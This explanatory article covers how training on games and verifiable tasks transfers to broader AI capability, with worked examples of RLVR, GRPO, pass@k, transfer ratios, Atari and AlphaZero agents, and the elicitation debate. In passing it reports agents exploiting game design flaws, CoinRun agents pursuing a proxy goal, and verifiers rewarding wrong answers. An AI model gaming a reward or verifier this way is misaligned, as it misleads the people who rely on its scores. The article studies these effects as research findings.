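# Transfer from game and benchmark training to open-ended AI capability

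## What transfer means and how it is measured

In machine learning, transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Taylor and Stone's 2009 survey of early work, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, described the core idea as experience at one task helping a system learn a related but different one. Transfer matters more now because developers train AI systems heavily on tasks that a computer can score by itself, such as games, logic puzzles, exam problems and coding tests. Much of the work people want from those systems, such as running a project or making a scientific discovery, can't be scored this way. Researchers disagree about how far skill carries over from the scoreable tasks to the rest, partly because they measure transfer in different ways.

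### How a language model learns from a verifier

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a very large body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers that people or a stronger model wrote, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from how they score.

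In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. The environment is the task setting in which the system acts, sees the results and receives a numerical reward. An update changes the policy's internal parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. For a game-playing program, the environment is the game and the reward might be the score. For a language model, the policy is the model, each action is a token, and the environment can be as simple as a maths problem and a way to mark the answer.

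In earlier post-training the marking usually fell to a reward model, a second model that had learned from people's preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a verifier in its place: a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the method under that name. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts. Half were school and competition maths problems, for which the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the key, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could check. The objective is:

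J(π) = E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy π writes to it. The verifier's reward v(x, y) is a fixed positive number for a correct response and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* used 10, and later papers mostly use 1. E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. The reference policy π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses that π writes. The coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Training searches for the policy with the largest J.

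The drift term affects transfer. When the *Tulu 3* team lowered β, the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score across the whole set of tests typically fell. Some recent work, such as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), still sets β to zero, which removes the drift term.

*Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the exact solution to the objective for β above zero. Under the ideal policy, the probability of each response is its probability under π₀ multiplied by exp(v/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and β at 0.5, each correct response becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to each wrong one, and a model that solved a problem 10% of the time would solve it about 45% of the time. A response with zero probability under π₀ would stay at zero. But real models give almost every response some tiny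 probability, and real training stops short of the ideal, so the formula does not settle whether RLVR teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable, which researchers call elicitation.

If the reward is 0 or 1 and the drift term is left out, J is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a wrong answer the verifier accepts therefore counts as much as a right one.

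### One training step

Suppose a model samples eight solutions to a maths problem, the usual group size according to Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The verifier passes three and fails five, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gives each solution an "advantage", which is its own reward minus the group average. The three correct solutions get +0.625 and the five wrong ones get −0.375. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.484, which gives about +1.29 and −0.77. *OR Else* (2026) traces GRPO to the DeepSeekMath model and then, at larger scale, to DeepSeek-R1.

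The update then makes the tokens in the three correct solutions more probable and those in the five wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in one round.

If all eight solutions pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Roitman therefore recommends keeping problems that the current model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and filtering again as it improves. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a solution, regardless of which step led to the result. A correct solution may contain a habit that helps anywhere (substituting the result back to check it), a trick that suits one kind of problem, and the exact layout from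 which the verifier extracts the answer. The update strengthens all of them at once. How far the training transfers depends on the mix of these, which can't be determined from the reward.

### Near, far and negative transfer

Researchers call the training task the source and the other task the target. Near transfer is transfer to targets that closely resemble the source, and far transfer is transfer to targets that share little with it on the surface. Transfer is negative when training on the source makes the system worse at the target. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 downloadable models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, performance rose by 2.87 percentage points inside the training domain and fell by 3.19 outside it. Changes outside the domain ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

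There is no agreed ruler for distance. A rough ordering, for a system that has trained on some levels of one game, looks like this:

| Target | What it shares with the training game | What marks the result |
|---|---|---|
| New levels of the same game | Rules, controls, appearance | The game's own score |
| A new game | Perhaps the controls, and the need to plan | The new game's score |
| An exam problem | Working in steps towards a fixed goal | An answer key |
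| Paid work | Little beyond keeping to a goal over many steps | A client or employer, sometimes weeks later |
| Research | Almost nothing on the surface | Experiments, other researchers, time |

An open-ended task has no fixed answer key, and choosing the problem and judging the result are part of the work. Research is the clearest example. Some paid work is also open-ended, such as deciding which product to build, but fixing a bug is not if a test suite can confirm the fix. Tasks towards the bottom of the table resemble the training tasks less and are also harder to score, so there is most evidence about near transfer, which is the least in doubt.

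Surface resemblance is an imperfect guide to how near two tasks are. Hu and colleagues put maths problems and programs in one class, though they look quite different on the page, because both call for fixed logical steps in a precise notation. They treat legal, medical and financial questions as another class. How near a task is also depends on what the model was trained on. For a model trained on exam maths, an exam problem is nearer than a game.

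### Counting successes with pass@k

Language models answer differently each time, so a score has to state how many tries the model had. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts contain a success about 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts over 99% of the time. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a benchmark's pass@k as thechance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over its problems. This average can hide how successes are distributed across problems. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem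 half of the time. With eight attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.6%.

In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting a measured success rate into the formula in its place underestimates pass@k on average. For example, if p is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. With two samples, the measured rate will be 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The formula turns these rates into estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1, so the average estimate is 0.625. The paper recommends drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all failures.

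### The transfer ratio and its traps

The simplest summary of transfer is a ratio:

transfer ratio = gain on the target ÷ gain on the source

If training raises a model's score by 20 points on the source and 4 points on the target, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of zero means no transfer, and a negative ratio means the target score fell, provided the source score rose. In older work on reinforcement learning, the same name refers to performance with transfer divided by performance without it, as *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. Under that definition, a ratio of 1 means transfer made no difference. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported ratios from 1.56 down to 0.36 across its training set-ups. At 0.36, the system earned about a third of the reward it would have earned without transfer.

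Unequal room for improvement makes ratios hard to compare. A target score that starts at 95% can rise by at most 5 points, so a source gain of 20 points caps the ratio at 0.25, however general the new skill is. The effect appears even within one training recipe. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the smaller of two *Tulu 3* models rose from 84.3% to 87.6% under RLVR. The larger one began and ended at 93.5%, probably because it had almost no room to improve.

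Dividing each gain by its starting score moves the distortion to the bottom of the scale, because low starting scores inflate relative gains. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used such an index, dividing the average relative gain on four non-maths reasoning tests by the average relative gain on four maths tests and multiplying by 100. One model, trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, scored +741.5, although its maths average rose only from 27.7 to 32.3 and its scores fell on two of the four non-maths tests. Nearly the whole figure came from a planning test on which its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548%. Without that test, the index would be about −25. A second model, trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, nearly doubled its maths average and improved on all four non-maths tests, but its index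 was only 79.6.

The ratio can also mislead when scores fall, because dividing one loss by another gives a positive number. Hu and colleagues tested a model trained on chat data that lost 26.0 points inside its domain and 4.7 points outside it. Its ratio is +0.18, almost the same as in the worked example above. A small gain inside the training domain can also inflate the ratio. Models trained only on maths gained 2.18 points on maths and 4.77 on code, a ratio of 2.2. Code may have benefited more, or there may just have been less left to gain in maths. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside both gains and both starting scores.

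### What a transfer claim needs

Even a clean gain on a distant target may have a dull explanation. Five controls rule out the common ones.

- The comparison should start from the same base model. Models that anyone can download differ in size, data and training method all at once, so Hu and colleagues backed up their survey of 18 with an experiment in which they trained three copies of one small model, with identical settings, on maths, code and knowledge-heavy questions.

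- The training budgets should be equal. Each of those three copies saw 40,000 problems once. A related choice is whether time spent on the source counts as a cost. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls it weak transfer when the accounting ignores that time and strong transfer when the system comes out ahead with the time included.

- Someone has to check whether the model has merely learned the answer format. This is easy to underrate. The *Tulu 3* team found that a more forgiving way of extracting answers could by itself add up to 10 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how to handle the problem. After training on counterexamples, its model went from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, a spectacular rise, but the paper rests its case on GSM8K, where the untrained model already formatted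 its answers properly. There the rise was from 83% to 88%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small base model gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever of four domains it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. The paper reads the maths gain as transfer. A similar gain from every source would also appear if any such training taught a raw base model to finish and present its answers.

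- Runs need repeating. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition exam that many papers use as a test, has 30 problems, so one lucky answer is worth 3.3 points. Hu and colleagues ran it 16 times per model. That averages out luck in answering; luck in training calls for several training runs from different random seeds, and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* used four.

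- The targets must be absent from training, which is what makes them held-out tasks. The *Tulu 3* team kept one set of tests for use during development and another for the finished models only. The split matters because tests can leak through choices as well as through data: the team picked its final small model from the saved versions by their scores on two of the development tests, a mild instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people use it as a target. For closed models the team conceded that it could not rule out training on the test questions.

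### Three separate questions

Arguments about this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that training on games and other narrow tasks generalises, so that a system gets better at things it never practised. Controlled training experiments can test that directly, with the measures above. Another is that skill at tests becomes skill at research. A model could generalise well from puzzles to exams and still be poor at choosing a problem worth solving, so exam scores cannot test this claim. Testing it requires giving models research to do and judging the results.

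The third claim is that capable systems must also train on real-world outcomes, which are the effects of an action outside the training system, such as a sale, a patch that a software project accepts, or a laboratory result. A single system that did open-ended work well without such training would refute this claim. A system that did such work poorly would be weaker evidence for it, because the system may have lacked real-world outcomes or may have needed more or better training of the kind it already had.

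## Game-playing agents trained from scratch

The game-playing agents of the 2010s offer a clean test of whether training on games generalises. Their networks started from random parameters, so anything an agent carried over to a second game had to come from the first. Language models trained on games, by contrast, already know a great deal from text. The game-playing agents usually carried over almost nothing, because of the way they learned.

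### How an Atari agent learns

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600 home console from the picture on the screen. Their deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each action the game allows (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). Each number predicts the points still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later points counting for less.

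At each step the agent usually takes the action with the highest number, and sometimes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives. The game returns a new picture and a change in the score. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring. The agent stores the step in a memory of the latest million frames. It then draws 32 stored steps at random and moves its prediction for each towards a target:

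target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next screen, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest prediction for any action from that screen. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose a shot in Space Invaders hits, so r is 1, and the best prediction for the next screen is 5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 5.95. If the network had predicted 5.5 for firing, the update raises that prediction a little. Each target includes a prediction about the next screen, so over many updates the credit for a hit spreads back to the moves that lined up the shot.

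DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. By 2015, DeepMind, the London laboratory that developed it, had brought the method to roughly the level of a professional games tester across 49 games. DeepMind used the same architecture and training settings for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each one.

Such a network learns very little about games in general. Its outputs forecast points in a single game, and its controls have meanings that hold only in that game. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the fire button starts a turn in one Atari game, shoots a fireball in another and speeds up movement in a third. The network's image filters respond to whatever shapes and colours help to forecast points. Some of these filters might be useful elsewhere, since most games have moving objects, but the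 training objective does not favour reusable filters over ones that work only for this game's graphics.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without training on any human games. Unlike DQN, it starts with the rules of the game and uses them to look ahead.

The network takes the position as a stack of grids. In chess, each 8-by-8 grid marks one kind of fact, such as where White's knights stand, and the stack covers the current position and the seven before it. The network outputs a probability p for every possible move and a value v between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move.

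To choose a move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each follows a line of play that the rules allow, favouring moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good values so far, or that the search has hardly tried. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own first guess. The program plays both sides to the end of the game and records the result z as +1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the network to reduce

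(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term trains the network to predict who wins. The sum trains it to propose at once the moves that the search found only after looking ahead. The next games start from this better network, so the search improves as well.

The method is the same for all three games, but the network's shape is not:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
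|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
| Grids in the input | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

DeepMind used the AlphaZero algorithm to master chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game because a chess network has no input for a Go board and no output for a Go move. Researchers could reuse the chess network's middle layers in a Go network, but those layers encode relations between chess pieces.

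### A general algorithm and a general agent

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reusing a learning procedure from reusing trained parameters. DQN and AlphaZero reuse the procedure, as does DreamerV3, a later system that learns a model of each environment and trains inside it. One configuration of DreamerV3 handles more than 150 tasks, but it learns a separate model and policy for each. Reusing the procedure means researchers no longer have to design a new program for every game, although the agent still has to learn each game from scratch.

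Other systems do share parameters across games. Multi-Game Decision Transformers, from 2022, are single networks trained on recorded play from 41 Atari games. Sharing a network doesn't by itself demonstrate transfer, because a large enough network could hold 41 unrelated skills. The informative test is a game outside the training set. The project included five such games, but the network was trained further on each one before being tested on it. The results can therefore show whether earlier games make a new one quicker to learn, but not whether the network could play it without that further training.

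The choice of what to hold out also matters. A new mode of the same game, which may change the opponents or the scoring, falls between a new level and a new game. According to Luo and colleagues, experiments with Atari games in 2018 showed that a policy could fail when only the mode changed.

### How many levels it takes

Atari games start in much the same way every time, so an agent has plenty of opportunity to memorise. Mnih and colleagues describe earlier agents, trained by an evolutionary method on exactly repeating sequences, that learned to exploit design flaws in several of the games. An evaluator who sees only scores from the training game can't tell memorised exploits from skill.

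OpenAI built CoinRun in 2018 to measure how well agents play levels they have not trained on. A program generates platform levels, and the agent has to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents on fixed sets of about 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000. The agents that did best on the new levels had trained on a different level in every episode.

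Procgen, which OpenAI released a year later, extended this design to 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on training levels. A person can usually manage a new level of a platform game after playing a few, but these agents needed thousands even for transfer within a single game, the nearest kind. Each agent trained on only one game, so success on new levels was not evidence of transfer between games.

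### Generating the tasks as well

DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the goals as well as the layout. XLand generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players. Each goal combines simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere while standing near a purple cube, and the agent receives it as part of its input. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, on 3.4 million tasks drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. These agents earned at least some reward on every held-out task that a human could solve. That is a low bar, but earlier agents had achieved nothing comparable on tasks they had never practised. The XLand agents also showed some competence at hand-written games, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

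Its successor, AdA (adaptive agent, 2023), had to work out hidden rules. In an enlarged XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, two objects might turn into a third on contact, and the agent could learn this only by trying. AdA gets several attempts at the same task and has a memory that spans them. Training rewarded its performance across these attempts, so early experiments were worthwhile if they helped later. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and all further learning happens in the memory. DeepMind reported that AdA adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as fast as human players.

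AdA's results are the best evidence from the period that an agent without any pretraining on text can learn something general. AdA learned a way of finding out how an unfamiliar task works. But every test task came from the world it had trained in, with the same body, physics and kinds of object, and the rules it had to discover followed a grammar that the designers had written. Its success is strong evidence that training on varied tasks helps an agent with new tasks from the same family, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on other kinds of task.

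### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), researchers at OpenAI examined what a CoinRun network had learned to detect and proposed an explanation for these results. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network forms interpretable features (ones a person can recognise as a coin or an enemy, for example) only for aspects of the environment that vary enough in training. Networks trained on more levels had more interpretable features and also did better on new levels.

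Training reinforces whatever predicts reward in the cases the agent meets. If some aspect of those cases never changes, a shortcut that relies on it earns as much reward as real understanding and is often easier to learn. In CoinRun, for example, the coin always sits at the far right of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn identical rewards. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, in work first published in 2021, their agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents had become skilled at avoiding obstacles, which varied during training, but had not learned that the coin was the goal.

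The same account fits the poor transfer between Atari games. Each game has one fixed set of colours, objects and rules, so training on a single game doesn't require a network to learn anything about projectiles beyond the few pixels that represent one on that screen. Even fifty games would provide only fifty fixed sets, with few variations in between. Transfer can then be negative, as it was in the Atari set-up with a transfer ratio of 0.36. The network's old features respond to the wrong things and its learned behaviour produces the wrong actions, so new training has to undo both. Photographs, by contrast, vary in many connected ways, and networks trained on them often do help with new visual tasks.

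The hypothesis has less direct support than this suggests. The link between interpretable features and generalisation in CoinRun is a correlation, and mismatched controls could cause negative transfer in Atari even if the visual features were excellent. More recent evidence also suggests that training on diverse games broadens an agent's competence only within limits. Luo and colleagues describe a controlled study that varied the amount of gameplay data, the diversity of the game worlds and the size of the model across 120 configurations. More diversity improved transfer to related worlds but brought limited gains in distant ones.

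### "Reward is enough" and the rules that never change

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton drew a much more ambitious conclusion from game-playing agents. They proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including perception, language, social skill and generalisation. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only goal is to get food. To do this well, it has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with rivals. A designer need not specify these abilities separately, because achieving the single goal requires all of them. AlphaZero demonstrates this on a small scale, as it developed openings, tactics and endgame technique from only wins and losses. Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, has since founded a company to pursue learning from experience.

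AlphaZero's narrowness does not count against this thesis. Go rewards only the abilities that Go requires, so an agent that maximises reward there should become good at Go and nothing else. The thesis is hard to test because it depends on the richness of the environment. If an agent fails to become general, a defender can always answer that its environment was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak. The paper also gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. A method that needs thousands of levels to play a platform game reliably might be able to produce general ability in principle, but require too much experience to be useful.

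*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024), a paper about game research in general, points out that almost all game training leaves out Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for situations in which there is no basis for assigning probabilities. In an ordinary game, an agent may not know how good a move is, but it can find out through more play. If the game involves chance, as with dice, it can learn the odds. The paper gives the examples of a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop, and a backgammon game that the players must finish as checkers with the remaining pieces. Everything the agent has learned about the value of a position is then worthless. The paper argues that the real world changes in this way all the time, and that games with fixed rules prepare an agent only for a world that does not.

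Samothrakis and colleagues propose a test that would train agents on, say, standard chess and chess variants and then have them play poker or backgammon after only five to ten demonstration runs, without access to the rules. They ran no agents on it, so their paper offers an argument without experimental results. A supporter of *Reward is enough* could reply that changing rules can be part of the environment, and that an agent will learn to cope with them if coping earns reward. AdA is a partial example. But once designers write a program to generate the changes, the changes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, so they are no longer unforeseeable. How much this matters depends on whether practice with many foreseen changes prepares an agent for one that nobody foresaw, which the XLand experiments did not test.

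Some of the pessimism of 2024 is out of date. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, scores up to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and its score reflects how efficiently a player acts compared with humans. But Astra had broad pretraining, so its score is not evidence that agents trained from scratch on games can do the same.

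### Where specialists still win

Agents trained on a single game still usually beat general-purpose models at that game. Fu and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 30-second runs of 20 Atari games. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which predate Astra. For 16 of the games, the researchers also used downloaded agents, each trained on that one game with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. The PPO agents ranked first on 14 of the 16. The large models had written instructions for each game, and the game paused while they computed their moves, so slowness can't explain the result.

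The models struggled mostly with following movement. On short diagnostic questions, their accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% for identifying or locating objects in a single frame, but from 47% to 74% for judging how something was moving. Fu and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 106 mistakes from actual play. It attributed 41 to misjudged motion or trajectories and only one to misunderstanding the rules. That classification is itself a model's judgement, but it suggests that these models differ sharply from the PPO agents, which track a ball very well but have no description of the game they are playing.

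The large models do far worse when games run in real time. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used coding agents to generate 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Each game could run at normal speed, run more slowly, or pause until the model acted. At the highest difficulty, Astra passed 9.0% of the games in real time, 17% when they ran four times slower, 48% at sixteen times slower and 57% at sixty-four times slower. With the games paused, it passed 75.0%. The tasks were identical, so most of Astra's real-time failures came from answering too late. One of the authors tried 20 of the games without practice and passed 45%.

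Aggarwal and Welleck did not train specialists on these games, so their work offers no direct comparison with an agent like DQN. Luo and colleagues made a related comparison on four public game benchmarks. When the games kept running while the models thought, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points to 17.6. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model with extensive further training on gameplay fell by only 4.4 points, to 29.5.

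Astra partly made up for its slowness when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code, and its real-time pass rate rose from 9.0% to 31.0%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that located each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The script was a game-playing program that worked for only one game, and Astra wrote it while the game was running.

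## What reinforcement learning changes in a pretrained language model

Unlike the Atari agents, a language model has already been trained on a large amount of human problem-solving when reinforcement learning starts, including proofs, worked exercises and arguments about bugs. Reinforcement learning can make the model use some of these approaches more often and others less. Transfer is more plausible than it was for the Atari agents because planning, checking and backtracking are useful in many subjects. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning also adds abilities that the pretrained model lacked.

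### How a reward reaches a habit

After solving an equation, a model may write that it will check the result and then substitute it back into the equation. It can also check its work after finishing a program or a logic puzzle. The same parameters produce the text in each case, so an update that makes checking more likely in algebra may also make it more likely in other tasks.

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it's not obvious how it could favour a useful habit over the text around it. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show that the effects separate on average over many samples. Let p be the model's chance of ending with a correct answer, given what it has written so far. The average credit for the next token is then proportional to

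Δp = p(after the token) − p(before the token)

Suppose a model is halfway through a problem with a 40% chance of success, and starting a check raises that to 60%. The check gets a credit of 0.2. A token that leaves the chance at 40% appears equally often in successes and failures, so the updates to it cancel out. The proof assumes large groups of samples and leaves out clipping and the drift term, so real training is noisier. It still shows how rewarding only correct answers can strengthen a general habit. But because p is the chance of success on the training problems, a habit that rarely helps on them gets little or no credit, even if it would be useful elsewhere.

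### The dispute over elicitation

Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while shrinking the set of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 60% on 70% of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
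|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more of the problems with 24 or more attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found crossovers of this kind in real models (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on six sets of maths problems, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and ran similar comparisons on coding and on maths with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate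 training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since a maths verifier usually checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one solution used valid reasoning. They also made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model's output, but the trained model still fell behind the base model at large k.

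Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find correct solutions more often but gives it no fundamentally new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test used only two problems, with 16 solutions to each. In contrast, a Qwen model trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, in this case DeepSeek-R1's, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

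The paper left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model. Liu, Diao and colleagues concluded in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. Longer training could help because it gives the model more chances to solve a hard problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of eight samples contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the problem when all eight fail. Over a hundred groups of eight, the chance of at least one success is 55%. But pass@256 fell over the course of Yue and colleagues' run, so extra steps of the same training would probably not have been enough.

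Yuan, Chen and colleagues gave another reply in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They had a model work out the output of artificial functions that transform strings of characters. They argue that reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill, which was combining functions it already knew. According to Pang and Wang, the habit of composing steps also carried over to new domains.

The two sides may disagree partly about what counts as new. If a problem needs three independent steps and the base model gets each one right 4% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 15,600 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model solves the problem one time in eight. Training has then put the solution within practical reach, although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

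### A chess model built from the beginning

It is hard to tell what reinforcement learning changes in ordinary language models, because their pretraining data is vast and their reasoning steps are hard to score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided both problems by working with chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

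Shen and colleagues then compared the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These opposing effects help explain why pass@1 rose throughout while pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models.

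They also tested whether training had simply sharpened the model's preferences. Pure sharpening would raise all the move probabilities to the same power and rescale them. With a power of 2, a move that had been twice as likely as another would become four times as likely. The fit was only moderate, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions, which counts against the simplest version of the elicitation view. But this doesn't show that the promoted moves were new, because a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries.

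The study's clearest result is that models that better predicted human moves before post-training also solved puzzles better after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed a similar dependence on pretraining.

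Shen and colleagues give the most detailed recent answer to the dispute. They conclude that reinforcement learning both amplifies and discovers, in proportions that depend on difficulty. Their models were small, however, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and each puzzle had exactly one accepted solution. After training, the models considered more alternatives but looked no further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves. The chess tests all used the same kind of puzzle as the training, so the study doesn't measure transfer to other tasks.

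### Rewards with no information in them

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's benchmark score even when the reward doesn't depend on which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.6 points, according to a critical review of such results by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu.

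The effect depends heavily on the model and the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, Llama models and OLMo 2 (a family with openly published training data) improved little or got worse under random rewards. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. The rewards themselves favour no answer, so their effects should average out to nothing. With a 20% clipping limit, however, a token whose probability is 0.9 can fall to the lower bound of 0.72 but cannot reach the upper bound of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore block updates that lower the token's probability but not updates that raise it. Strengthening an existing habit raises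 the score if the habit is a good one, as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code seems to be.

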